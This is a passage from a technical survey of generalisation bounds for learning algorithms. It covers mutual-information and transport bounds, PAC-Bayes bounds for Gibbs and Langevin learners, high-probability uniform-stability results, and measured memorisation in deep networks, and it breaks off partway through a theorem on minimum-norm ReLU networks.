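Mutual information measures how well one can distinguish two distributions, while transport cost measures the distance between them. Suppose the data are $n = 10,000$ standard Gaussian numbers, the learner returns their mean $w$, and the loss on an example $z$ is $|w-z|$. Knowing one training example $z$ shifts the distribution of the mean by $z/n$ and hardly changes its width. The average transport cost and the true generalisation gap are both about $0.8/n$, or 0.00008. The mutual information between the mean and the whole sample is infinite, because the mean is an exact function of continuous data. The mutual information between the mean and a single example is about 0.00005 nats. With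 the parameters confined to an interval of length 1, this gives a bound of 0.005, roughly sixty times the gap.

Zhang, Liu and Tao conclude that a deep network's generalisation gap falls exponentially with its number of layers, since every noisy or non-invertible layer loses information about the data. This cannot be right as stated, because their bound is proportional to the diameter of the output layer's parameter space. Freezing the output layer would make the bound zero, even though the layers below could still memorise the training labels.

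### Exact fitting

By the replacement identity and the basic step, the expected gap is at most $L$ times the average of $\mathcal W_1(P_S,P_{S^{(i)}})$. An interpolating learner's gap is at least $R^*$, so this average distance is at least $R^*/L$. When labels are noisy, no choice of coupling can bring the transport cost below this bound.

Optimal transport adds nothing when the learner makes no random choices. The minimum-norm interpolator gives one solution for a given sample, so its two output distributions are single points with only one possible coupling, and the Wasserstein distance between them is the distance between the two solutions. In the model of pure noise on a sphere, that distance stays large even when the excess risk is close to zero.

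One can also change the distance, comparing two predictors by the root-mean-square difference of their predictions at a fresh input. For a deterministic learner, this leads back to $\beta_2$. For a randomised learner, the transport distance built on this comparison bounds the change in its average prediction, and the Efron–Stein inequality then bounds how much that average varies between samples. With this distance the basic step no longer applies, because predictors that agree at almost every fresh input can have very different losses at a training point.

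Gibbs learners approach exact fitting only at low temperature. With squared loss, a nearly flat prior and a linear model whose training examples have linearly independent feature vectors, the $n$ training residuals are independent Gaussians with variance $n/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the inverse temperature. This variance is also the average training loss. Reducing this loss to 0.01 requires $\tau=50n$, which is 500,000 for 10,000 examples, whereas a $\tau$ of order $\ln n$ would be around 9.

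### Low-temperature bounds from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on Gibbs and Langevin learners has removed the exponential constants, mostly by comparing the output distribution with the prior instead of comparing output distributions from neighbouring samples. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) theorems bound the generalisation gap by the relative entropy of the output distribution with respect to the prior, divided by $n$, or by the square root of that ratio.

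Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, study continuous Langevin dynamics that start from the prior and have the Gibbs distribution $G$ as their stationary distribution. Let $P_t$ be the distribution of the parameters at time $t$. Its relative entropy to $G$ never increases, a form of the second law of thermodynamics. Since $\ln(G/\pi)=-\tau R_S-\ln Z$, where $Z$ is the normalising constant,

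$$\mathrm{KL}(P_t\|\pi)=\mathrm{KL}(P_t\|G)+\mathbb{E}_{P_t}\ln\frac G\pi\le\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|G)+\mathbb{E}_{P_t}\ln\frac G\pi=\tau\,\mathbb{E}_\pi R_S-\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{P_t}R_S.$$

The constant $Z$ cancels, and with it any need to know how quickly the process converges. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, the expected gap at any time is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau\,\mathbb{E}_\pi R_S+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

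Earlier time-independent bounds of this kind either grew exponentially in $\tau$ or depended on gradients along the training path. With 10,000 examples, an initial loss of 0.69 and $\delta=0.05$, this bound is 0.19 at $\tau=1{,}000$ and 0.59 at $\tau=10{,}000$. At $\tau=500{,}000$ it is 4.2, which is too large to be useful in the interpolating regime.

The bound works partly by ruling out an exact fit to the training data. If the labels are fair coin flips, every classifier has risk 1/2, and at $\tau=1{,}000$ the average training error must stay above 0.31 for at least 95% of samples. Harel and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the noise added during training then prevents a misleadingly low training error on data that nobody could learn from. On a few small two-class problems, they found noise levels at which the training error plus the bound was below 0.5. The theorem requires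 infinitesimal steps and either a bounded domain or weight decay matched to the initial distribution.

As the random-label experiments imply, a bound that survives at any temperature has to depend on the data. Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, uses the prior probability $V$ of the predictors with the lowest training error. If that lowest error is zero and the Gibbs learner draws a predictor that attains it, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

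$$R\le1-e^{-B},\qquad B=\frac1n\Big(\ln\frac1V+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\Big).$$

The inverse temperature does not appear in the bound. With 10,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$ and $V=e^{-100}$, the risk is at most 0.011, so the bound can be small even when good predictors are extremely rare under the prior.

A counting argument shows how label noise affects the bound. Predictors that fit different labellings of the same inputs are different predictors, so the values of $V$ for all $2^n$ labellings add up to at most 1. For random labels, $V$ is therefore typically no more than about $2^{-n}$, and the bound is 1/2, which is the true risk. If correct labels flip with probability 0.1, $V$ is typically at most about $e^{-0.325n}$, and the bound cannot fall below 0.28. A bound of 0.28 is informative for a learner that fits every wrong label, but the Bayes risk is 0.1, so the bound could never be used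 to detect benign overfitting.

Nobody can estimate a probability like $e^{-100}$ by sampling from the prior. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, found a quantity that one can approximate. The derivative of $-\ln Z$ with respect to $\tau$ is the Gibbs learner's mean training loss, so

$$-\ln Z=\int_0^\tau\mathbb{E}_{G_s}R_S\,ds,$$

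where $G_s$ is the Gibbs distribution at inverse temperature $s$. For a predictor with zero training loss, this area under the curve takes the place of $\ln(1/V)$, which it never exceeds. With true labels the training loss drops quickly as the temperature falls, and the area is small. With random labels it drops slowly, even if both curves end near zero.

Maurer and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers by Langevin dynamics on 8,000 images, at inverse temperatures up to 64,000. On MNIST, with the digits divided into 0–4 and 5–9, the training error for true labels fell from 0.5 to 0.17 by $\tau=500$. For random labels, the training error was about 0.1 or less at the lowest temperature, where the bound on the test error correctly stayed above 0.5. For true labels, the bound was close to the test error both on MNIST and on a CIFAR-10 task of telling animals from vehicles. On the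 full MNIST data, with all ten digits, a fully connected network had 1.2% training error, 3.4% test error and a bound of 24.7%.

These figures rely on a correction that Maurer and colleagues could not prove in general. Known convergence guarantees would require steps of about $10^{-7}$ even for their smallest network, so the sampled distributions may differ noticeably from the Gibbs distribution. To correct for this, they rescaled the measured area by the smallest factor that brings the bound for random labels to 1/2, and applied the same factor to the true labels. The factor was 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for CIFAR-10, so the correction made the bounds tighter. They sketch a justification for Bayesian linear regression in the zero-temperature limit. For networks, the evidence is that the corrected bound held in every case they tried.

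## Bounds that hold for almost every sample, 2002 to 2026

Most of the stability bounds so far limit the expected gap, in which positive and negative gaps on different samples can cancel. Someone who trains a model has only one sample, and the gap on that sample can be large even when the expected gap is small. Markov's inequality shows that a quantity with a small average is rarely large, but only if the quantity is never negative, so it does not apply to the gap itself.

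For learners that minimise the empirical risk, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues bounded the mean absolute gap by a quantity of order $\gamma+1/\sqrt n$ when losses lie between 0 and 1. Markov's inequality turns this into a bound that holds for most samples. With 10,000 examples and $\gamma=0.01$, the quantity is 0.02, but covering 99% of samples multiplies it by 100. The resulting bound of 2 is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1.

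Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, give a practical reason for wanting a stronger guarantee. People often train many models with different settings and keep the one with the lowest training error, so the guarantee must hold for all of them at once. With 1,000 models and a total failure probability of 0.01, each guarantee may fail with probability $\delta$ of at most 0.00001. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.00001 makes a bound proportional to $1/\delta$ a thousand times larger, but one proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)$ only 2.5 times larger.

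### Stability error and sampling error

Let losses lie between 0 and $M$, write $f_S(z)=\ell(A(S),z)$ for the loss of the learned predictor, and let $\bar f(z)$ be its average over samples. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen split the gap into two parts:

$$\Big[\mathbb{E}_Z(f_S-\bar f)(Z)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(f_S-\bar f)(Z_i)\Big]+\Big[\mathbb{E}_Z\bar f(Z)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bar f(Z_i)\Big].$$

The second bracket is the sampling error. The function $\bar f$ does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds this error by $M\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, or 0.015 for $M=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$. Even a learner that ignores its data has this error. The first bracket is the stability error, which comes from the predictor's dependence on the sample and is therefore zero for such a learner.

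Bousquet and Elisseeff controlled both parts together with McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality. If replacing any one of $n$ independent inputs changes a quantity by at most $c$, that quantity exceeds its mean by more than $c\sqrt{n\ln(1/\delta)/2}$ with probability at most $\delta$. Replacing $Z_i$ changes the risk by at most $\gamma$. It changes the training loss at each of the other $n-1$ examples by at most $\gamma$ too, and the loss in the $i$-th place by at most $M$, so the empirical risk changes by at most $\gamma+M/n$. Hence $c=2\gamma+M/n$. The mean of the gap is at most $\gamma$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is at most

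$$\gamma+\gamma\sqrt{2n\ln(1/\delta)}+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If $\gamma$ is of order $1/n$, the stability term is no larger than the sampling term. But if $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$, the stability term equals $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$, which is 3.03 at $\delta=0.01$ for every sample size, and the bound fails. This matters because, as Feldman and Vondrák point out, both penalised convex learning and gradient descent on smooth convex losses reach their best expected risk when $\gamma$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

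### Terms that hardly move together

The extra factor of $\sqrt n$ comes from the proof. To see why, consider

$$g_i=\mathbb{E}_{Z_i'}\big[R(A(S^{(i)}))-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z_i)\big],$$

the gap at $Z_i$ for a predictor trained without it. The average of $g_1,\dots,g_n$ differs from the true gap by at most $2\gamma$. Each $g_i$ has mean zero when the other examples are fixed, and replacing another example $Z_j$ changes it by at most $2\gamma$. Let $g_i^{(j)}$ be its value after that replacement. Then for $i\ne j$

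$$\mathbb{E}\,g_ig_j=\mathbb{E}\big[(g_i-g_i^{(j)})(g_j-g_j^{(i)})\big]\le4\gamma^2,$$

because the other three products on the right average to zero. Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, observe that the 2002 argument ignores this weak correlation. It would give the same stability term if all $n$ fluctuations were copies of one random variable.

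The correlation bound limits the mean square of the average of the $g_i$ to at most $4\gamma^2+M^2/n$, so the root mean square of the gap is at most $2\gamma+\sqrt{4\gamma^2+M^2/n}$. For $\gamma=0.01$, $M=1$ and 10,000 examples, this is 0.042. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the gap by 0.42 for 99% of samples, compared with 3.06 from bounded differences. However, the Chebyshev bound grows quickly as $\delta$ shrinks, because it divides by $\sqrt\delta$.

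Feldman and Vondrák had proved a second-moment bound of this order in 2018, together with a stability term of order $\sqrt{\gamma M\ln(1/\delta)}$. Their proof used tools from differential privacy, but their 2019 paper gives a much simpler argument. It divides the sample into blocks of $n'$ examples. If the examples outside a block are held fixed, the gap measured on that block satisfies the 2002 bound with $n'$ in place of $n$, which for $M=1$ is of order $\gamma\sqrt{n'}+1/\sqrt{n'}$. The full gap is the average over the blocks. The best choice is $n'=1/\gamma$, which gives $2\sqrt\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.01$, each block contains 100 examples.

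The proof of the main 2019 result applies this reduction repeatedly, removing part of the loss's range at each stage, and gives a stability term of order $\gamma\ln n\,\ln(n/\delta)$. Bousquet and colleagues shortened the proof and reduced the term to $\gamma\ln n\,\ln(1/\delta)$.

They worked with moments, $\|X\|_p=(\mathbb{E}|X|^p)^{1/p}$. By Markov's inequality, $|X|$ exceeds $e\|X\|_p$ with probability at most $e^{-p}$, so a moment bound proportional to $p$ becomes a tail bound proportional to $\ln(1/\delta)$. Their proof groups the examples into blocks of size 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $n$, and averages each $g_i$ over the other examples in its block. Moving from blocks of size $b$ to blocks of size $2b$ averages out $b$ more examples, which changes each $g_i$ by about $\gamma\sqrt{pb}$. Within a block of size $b$, these changes are independent once the outside examples are fixed, so they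 add up to about $\sqrt{pb}\cdot\gamma\sqrt{pb}=pb\gamma$. The $n/b$ blocks together contribute about $pn\gamma$, which doesn't depend on $b$. Each doubling therefore adds the same amount, and the number of doublings (14 for 10,000 examples) grows in proportion to $\ln n$, which gives the bound its factor of $\ln n$.

The table compares the bounds at $n=10{,}000$, $\gamma=0.01$ and $M=1$. All constants are set to 1, so the figures show only how the formulas scale. Every whole bound includes the sampling error. The last row gives the 2026 result, which is discussed later.

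| Bound | Stability term | Its value at $\delta=0.01$ | Whole bound, $\delta=0.01$ | Whole bound, $\delta=10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | $\gamma\sqrt{n\ln(1/\delta)}$ | 2.15 | 2.17 | 3.75 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018, second moment | $\gamma/\sqrt\delta$ | 0.10 | 0.14 | 14 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018, tail | $\sqrt{\gamma M\ln(1/\delta)}$ | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
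| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | $\gamma\ln n\,\ln(n/\delta)$ | 1.27 | 1.29 | 2.16 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | $\gamma\ln n\,\ln(1/\delta)$ | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.31 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | $\gamma\ln(1/\delta)$ | 0.046 | 0.068 | 0.18 |

A bound with a better rate can still be larger at a given sample size. If $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$ and $\delta=0.01$, the fifth row's formula, with its logarithm included, falls below the 2018 tail bound only at about 700,000 examples.

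Stochastic gradient descent has a second source of randomness, the choice of examples at each step. Hardt and colleagues had averaged over it. Feldman and Vondrák showed that, for most standard ways of choosing batches, the stability of a run stays close to its average, so a bound for a single run is larger by at most another logarithmic factor.

### Removing the logarithm

Bousquet and colleagues asked whether the factor $\ln n$ was necessary. It is not. In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that for every $p\ge2$

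$$\|R(A(S))-R_S(A(S))\|_p\le33\,p\gamma+M\sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}}.$$

Their proof first subtracts from each $g_i$ its average given $Z_i$. Those averages are independent and produce the sampling term. The remainder $h_i$ has mean zero both when $Z_i$ is fixed and when all the other examples are fixed.

Suppose first that each example is a fair random sign $\varepsilon_i=\pm1$. Then $h_i$ must have the form $\varepsilon_iq_i$, where $q_i$ depends only on the other signs. To bound all moments of $\sum_ih_i$ at the scale $n\gamma$, it is enough to bound the mean of its exponential after dividing by a multiple of $n\gamma$. An elementary inequality reduces most of that task to bounding

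$$\mathbb{E}\prod_{i=1}^n(1+\varepsilon_ia_i),$$

where $a_i$ is a rescaled $q_i$. It is at most a small constant $c$ in absolute value, and flipping one other sign changes it by at most $2c/n$. If the $a_i$ were constants, the expected product would be exactly 1. The difficulty is that they depend on the signs.

The expected product equals the expected number of fixed points of a random map on sign vectors. The map uses independent thresholds $U_i$, uniform between $-1$ and $1$, and sends each sign vector $x$ to the vector whose $i$-th entry is $+1$ if $U_i\le a_i(x)$ and $-1$ otherwise. The probability that $x$ is mapped to itself is $\prod_i(1+x_ia_i(x))/2$. The sum of these probabilities over all $2^n$ vectors is the expected number of fixed points, and it is also the expected product.

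Two fixed points are unlikely to occur together. If $x$ and $y$ differ in $s$ places, then in each of those places $U_i$ must fall between $a_i(x)$ and $a_i(y)$. These numbers are at most $2c(s-1)/n$ apart, since $a_i$ ignores the $i$-th sign. Given that $x$ is a fixed point, $y$ is one too with probability at most

$$\Big(\frac{2c(s-1)}{(1-c)n}\Big)^s.$$

There are at most $(en/s)^s$ such vectors $y$, so the powers of $n$ cancel. With the value of $c$ used in the proof, the expected number of fixed points is below 6.5 for every $n$. The calculation involves neither a sum over block sizes nor $\ln n$.

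For other kinds of examples, the proof pairs each $Z_i$ with a fresh copy and selects one of the two by a coin flip. Once the pairs are fixed, the sample is again described by a vector of signs. This step disturbs one of the two mean-zero conditions, but bounded differences are enough to control the resulting error.

In November, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen gave a different proof that also covers gradients and other vector-valued quantities. It allows each position in the sample to have its own sensitivity $\gamma_j$ and replaces $\gamma$ with their root mean square. If 100 of 10,000 positions have sensitivity 0.1 and the rest have none, the root mean square is 0.01.

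The constants are still large. With $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$ and $\delta=0.01$, the August bound falls below 1 only from about 363,000 examples. Below roughly 38,000 examples, the 2002 stability term is smaller at this $\delta$ for every $\gamma$. The August bound improves the rate, since at $\gamma=1/\sqrt n$ it tends to zero as $n$ grows, while the 2002 bound does not.

### No better bound from $\gamma$ alone

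An example from Bousquet and colleagues suggested that a better proof could not reduce $\gamma\ln(1/\delta)$ further, for instance to $\gamma\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$. But the example consisted of abstract functions $g_i$ with values as large as $n\gamma$, which no learner with a bounded loss produces.

*The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) explains why that example can't be turned directly into a learner. Suppose the $n$ examples are random signs with sum $T$, and the learner lowers its loss by $\gamma T$ at $+1$ and raises it by the same amount at $-1$. The gap is then $\gamma T^2/n$. With probability around $e^{-p}$, $T$ is of order $\sqrt{np}$ and the gap is of order $\gamma p$, as desired. But the loss then moves by about $\gamma\sqrt{np}$. With $\gamma=0.01$ and $n=10{,}000$, that is $\sqrt p$, which exceeds the whole range of a loss between 0 and 1 once $p$ is greater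 than 1. Clipping the loss to that range removes the part of the tail that the example was meant to show.

The remedy is to use a huge number of features, each present in half of all inputs. In the version Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen constructed in November, the learner counts how many training examples have each feature and reacts only if a count exceeds three quarters of the sample. This is extremely rare for any one feature, but there are enough features that it occasionally happens to one of them.

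If the count exceeds the threshold by $r$, the learner lowers its loss by $\gamma r/2$ wherever that feature is present. At least three quarters of the training examples have the feature, but only half of new ones do, so this adds at least $\gamma r/8$ to the gap. Replacing one example changes a count by at most 1, so the learner is stable. Increasing $r$ by 1 makes such an excess at most eight times less likely, so a gap of order $\gamma p$ has probability at least $e^{-p}$. The loss changes by only about $\gamma p$, so it stays within its range until $\gamma p$ is comparable to $M$.

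Dewasurendra had used rare features in the same way in August, with several thresholds of different widths, for ordinary regression with absolute loss and all labels equal to zero. That construction covers every $p$ from 1 up to a constant fraction of $n$. The November one covers all $p\ge1$. Combined with the upper bound, it shows that the largest possible $p$-th moment of the gap, over all $\gamma$-stable deterministic learners with losses between 0 and $M$, is within constant factors of

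$$\min\Big\{M,\ \gamma p+M\sqrt{\frac pn}\Big\}.$$

Both constructions need a number of features exponential in $n$, and nobody would use such a learner, so they don't show that any practical method has these tails. But they settle what follows from $\gamma$ and $M$ alone. Dewasurendra concludes that a sharper guarantee for a particular optimiser must also use something else, such as curvature or a data-dependent stability measure.

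### Faster rates for the excess risk

A bound on the gap must include the sampling term $M/\sqrt n$, but a bound on the excess risk can sometimes avoid it. The excess risk depends on the difference $\ell(w,z)-\ell(w^*,z)$, where $w^*$ is the best parameter vector in the class, and this difference fluctuates less as $w$ approaches $w^*$.

Suppose the loss includes a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ and is otherwise convex, so that the risk exceeds its minimum by at least $\lambda\|w-w^*\|^2$. If the loss changes by at most $L$ times the distance between parameter vectors, the variance of the difference is at most

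$$L^2\|w-w^*\|^2\le\frac{L^2}{\lambda}\big(R(w)-R(w^*)\big).$$

Write $x$ for the excess risk of the empirical minimiser and $a$ for the stability term plus a remainder of order $1/n$. Ignoring constants, Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance where Hoeffding's uses the range, gives

$$x\le a+\sqrt{\frac{L^2x\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x\le2a+\frac{L^2\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda n}.$$

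Since $\gamma\le L^2/(\lambda n)$ for this learner, the excess risk is of order $L^2\ln(1/\delta)/(\lambda n)$. For fixed $\lambda$, it falls like $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$, though the excess is measured on the penalised risk.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had proved this rate in expectation in 2009, and applying Markov's inequality gives a bound with a factor of $1/\delta$. In 2021, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy replaced that factor with $\ln n\,\ln(1/\delta)$ by combining stability with the variance argument. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the $\ln n$ in November 2026. With 10,000 examples, $L=1$, $\lambda=0.1$, $\delta=0.01$ and constants set to 1, the three bounds are 0.1, 0.042 and 0.0046. The constant Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen prove is 1,310, so a guarantee below 0.1 with the same $L$, $\lambda$ and $\delta$ requires about 430,000 examples.

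Even faster rates are possible when the excess risk is at most a constant times the squared gradient of the risk. If replacing an example changes gradients by order $1/n$, training ends with an empirical gradient of that order, and the gradient noise near the optimum has variance of order $1/n$, then the gradient of the true risk is also of order $1/n$ and the excess risk is of order $1/n^2$. If the noise variance stays fixed as $n$ grows, the rate returns to $1/n$, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen give a squared-loss example in which no faster rate is possible.

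### What the sharper bounds do for exact fitting

These results don't help with an interpolating learner if its labels are noisy. The earlier lower bound showed that $\gamma$ is at least 1/2 with two labels and classification loss, so at $\delta=0.01$ the term $\gamma\ln(1/\delta)$ is at least 2.3. The old bounds left open the possibility that a better use of $\gamma$ might help, but the matching constructions rule it out.

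Low noise is more promising. The November bound replaces the range $M$ in the main sampling term with the standard deviation of the learned predictor's loss, whose square is at most $M\,R(A(S))$. Solving the resulting inequality for the risk gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and $q=\ln(e^2/\delta)$,

$$R(A(S))\le2R_S(A(S))+168\,\gamma q+\frac{12Mq}{n}.$$

If the training error and $\gamma$ are both of order $1/n$, so is the risk. With a million examples, $\gamma=1/n$, $M=1$, $\delta=0.01$ and zero training error, this bound guarantees a risk of at most 0.0012, compared with 0.0046 from the 2002 bound.

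A small problem shows which learners can use this bound. It has two equally likely inputs, and the correct label is always 1. The learner keeps one number for each input, starts both at 0 and runs gradient descent on the squared loss with very small steps that add up to $s$. If a share $u$ of the sample has a given input, the loss on that input falls to $e^{-4us}$. Replacing one example changes $u$ by at most $1/n$, so $\gamma\le4s/n$. At $s=5$, $\gamma$ is at most $20/n$ and the training loss on a balanced sample is about 0.00005. The bound therefore applies at its fast rate until the risk is nearly that small.

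Suppose the same learner runs until it fits its training data exactly. If the sample contains only the first input, the number for the second input stays at 0 and the loss on that input is 1. Replacing one example with the second input lowers that loss to 0, so $\gamma=1$ even though every label is correct.

The same is true of any exact interpolator. If it is trained on $n$ copies of one example $z$, then retrained with one copy replaced by another possible example $z'$, its loss at $z'$ becomes zero, so that loss was at most $\gamma$ before the replacement. An interpolating learner with small $\gamma$ must therefore predict well everywhere after seeing a single distinct example. Low noise hardly helps exact interpolators, though it does help learners that stop just short of an exact fit.

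Bousquet and colleagues suggest comparing an interpolating learner's risk with its leave-one-out error instead of its training error, and excluding training points from the test points used to define $\gamma$. This works for the learner that memorises its training labels and predicts their mean at all other inputs, because replacing one training point changes the mean by at most $1/n$ when labels lie between 0 and 1.

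It fails for any interpolator whose predictions vary continuously, if inputs have a continuous distribution and noise can put either label on any input. The test point can still be arbitrarily close to $X_i$ and have the same label, and the change in loss there approaches the change at $Z_i$. The modified $\gamma$ is therefore still at least the Bayes risk. Bousquet and colleagues say that analysing realistic interpolating methods would need more work, perhaps with an averaged notion such as hypothesis stability.

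Averaged notions of stability already imply a bound that holds for most samples. For the nearest-neighbour rule with 10% label noise, Devroye and Wagner's inequality bounded the mean squared difference between leave-one-out error and risk by about $1.04/n$. By Chebyshev's inequality, with 10,000 examples the two differ by at most about 0.10 for 99% of samples. For 99.99% of samples, the same argument gives a bound of 1.02, which is uninformative because error and risk both lie between 0 and 1.

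## Deep networks and measured sensitivity, 2020 to 2026

No formula gives the effect of one training example on a deep network, but one can measure the effect by retraining. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, did this for every training image in three standard collections. They define the memorisation score of example $i$ as

$$\operatorname{mem}_i=\mathbb P\big[A(S)(X_i)=Y_i\big]-\mathbb P\big[A(S^{\setminus i})(X_i)=Y_i\big],$$

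where the probabilities run over the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The score is the rise in expected classification loss at $Z_i$ when $Z_i$ leaves the sample, so it is training-point sensitivity under another name. A typical image that the network classifies correctly either way scores 0. A mislabelled image that the network gets "right" only after training on it scores 1. For an interpolating network, the average score is the leave-one-out error.

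### Scores from random subsets

Measuring the scores directly is impractical, because an accuracy of 0.1 takes about 100 training runs per deleted image, or five million runs for 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the images, so that every run provides evidence about every image, either as a training image or as one left out. They trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 categories), and 2,000 for ImageNet. By their error bound, the standard error of a score is at most about 0.035 with 4,000 runs and 0.05 with 2,000. Each estimated score is an average over random subsets rather than the score for one fixed sample, which if anything brings it closer to the expected sensitivities in the theory.

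On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 scored above 0.25, which is about what one would expect. Networks trained on 70% of the data had a test accuracy of 72.3%, and they should do about as well on left-out training images as on test images, so if they fitted nearly all the images they were trained on, the average score must be close to 0.28. Memorisation played a much smaller part on MNIST, where the images vary little and each class has thousands of them.

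The images with high memorisation scores were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones. Removing the 32% of ImageNet with scores of at least 0.3 lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than average, even though some were mislabelled.

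ResNet18, Inception and DenseNet also memorised much the same CIFAR-100 images as the ResNet50 in the main experiments, and the differences in scores between architectures corresponded to their differences in accuracy.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a version of the experiment that needed less compute, but it failed badly. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features and refitted only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then scored above 0.25, because the left-out images had already shaped the features and omitting them from the last layer removed little of their influence. A leave-one-out error computed from the last layer alone would therefore be very low even for a network that misclassifies 24% of test images. Bachmann and colleagues avoided this problem when they refitted top layers on CIFAR-10, because their features came from ImageNet.

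### Where memorised examples matter

The same runs show how each training image affects accuracy on each test image. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the probability of a correct answer on the test image by at least 0.15.

| Collection | Pairs | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by one training image only |
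|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

In most pairs, the two images look alike to a human viewer. The strongest effects, above 0.4, nearly always come from near-duplicates or photographs from one series, which are present because of how people assembled the collections. But more than 80% of the effects are weaker, and these mostly come from similar images from different sources. The selection is somewhat noisy, with about 82% of the pairs matching between two separate sets of 2,000 runs on CIFAR-100.

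Feldman and Zhang then removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs (at most 1,015). Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall, so the removal had little effect on accuracy for the other test images.

These numbers also give a lower bound on fresh-point sensitivity for the most influential 2% of the data. Removing these images one after another raises the test error by an average of at least 0.000025, or $1.25/n$, per image, so predictions must change on at least that share of fresh inputs. Sensitivity to these images is therefore at least of order $1/n$, as for the nearest-neighbour rule. The experiment settles little about the other 98%, because an effect of 0.001 on one test image is too small to detect with a standard error of 0.035, yet 50,000 such effects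 could matter.

Feldman had earlier proposed a reason why memorisation might be necessary, not merely harmless. Suppose there are 10,000 examples and 10,000 equally likely groups of similar inputs. Each group has one correct label, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and there is no label noise. A learner that remembers the label of every group it has seen, and answers 0 for the others, has no examples from about 37% of the groups, so its risk is 0.18. A learner that also answers 0 for groups with only one example has risk 0.37. The first learner's average memorisation score is also 0.18, and deleting an example changes its prediction at a fresh input with probability $0.18/n$. This sensitivity arises because the learner still has too little data, and removing it would make the learner less accurate.

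If some of the lone examples are mislabelled, the learner cannot tell them from useful ones and must memorise both. Feldman and Zhang see this as an advantage over the theory of benign overfitting, which shows that exact fitting can be harmless but does not explain why it would be desirable. Their explanation requires mostly correct labels. It concerns images for which one example carries information about others, whereas in models of pure label noise an example carries no such information.

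### Letting sensitivity depend on the test point

Uniform stability ignores this concentration, since it assigns the largest effect to every pair of training example and test point. *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability* (2020) replaces the constant with a function of both:

$$\big|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S^{\setminus i}),z)\big|\le\beta(Z_i,z).$$

Loosely, the resulting bound on the generalisation gap depends on the expected value of $\beta$, where the classical bounds depend on its maximum.

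The average change in predictions can be much smaller than the maximum. Suppose inputs fall into 100 equally likely groups, the learner predicts the average label in the input's group, and each group contains 100 of the 10,000 training examples. Deleting an example changes predictions by up to about 0.01 within its group and not at all elsewhere. The average change over fresh inputs is then about 0.0001, a hundredth of the maximum. The paper derives tighter bounds in many situations for support vector machines, penalised least squares and stochastic gradient descent, but leaves applying them to deep networks in practice for later work.

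Exact fitting of noisy labels creates a more basic obstacle. Kutin and Niyogi's memorising rule never changes its prediction at a fresh input after a deletion, so the expected value of $\beta$ can be zero while the generalisation gap is 0.3. A correct theorem therefore can't bound the gap by that expected value alone. It must also restrict $\beta$ at or near the deleted example, where a learner that fits noisy labels exactly cannot be stable. Local elasticity describes Feldman and Zhang's measurements well, but a bound on the gap can't make full use of it when the learner fits noisy labels exactly.

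### Minimum-norm deep networks

El Harzli and colleagues ask for stability at most fresh inputs, which interpolation does not rule out. Their networks are fully connected, with $L$ layers, no bias terms and one real output. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and then sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function). Inputs to the network have length at most 1 and labels are $\pm1$. The learner returns a network with the smallest sum of squared weights among all networks of a given shape that fit the sample exactly. For their theorem, they assume that some procedure finds such a network.

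Let $h(x)$ be the output of the first $k-1$ layers and $v$ the input direction that the next matrix, $W_k$, stretches most. The stable part of the network is the single number $f(x)=\langle v,h(x)\rangle$. The theorem has three main conditions:

1. A network whose weight matrices all have Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of squared entries) at most $B$ can fit the sample.
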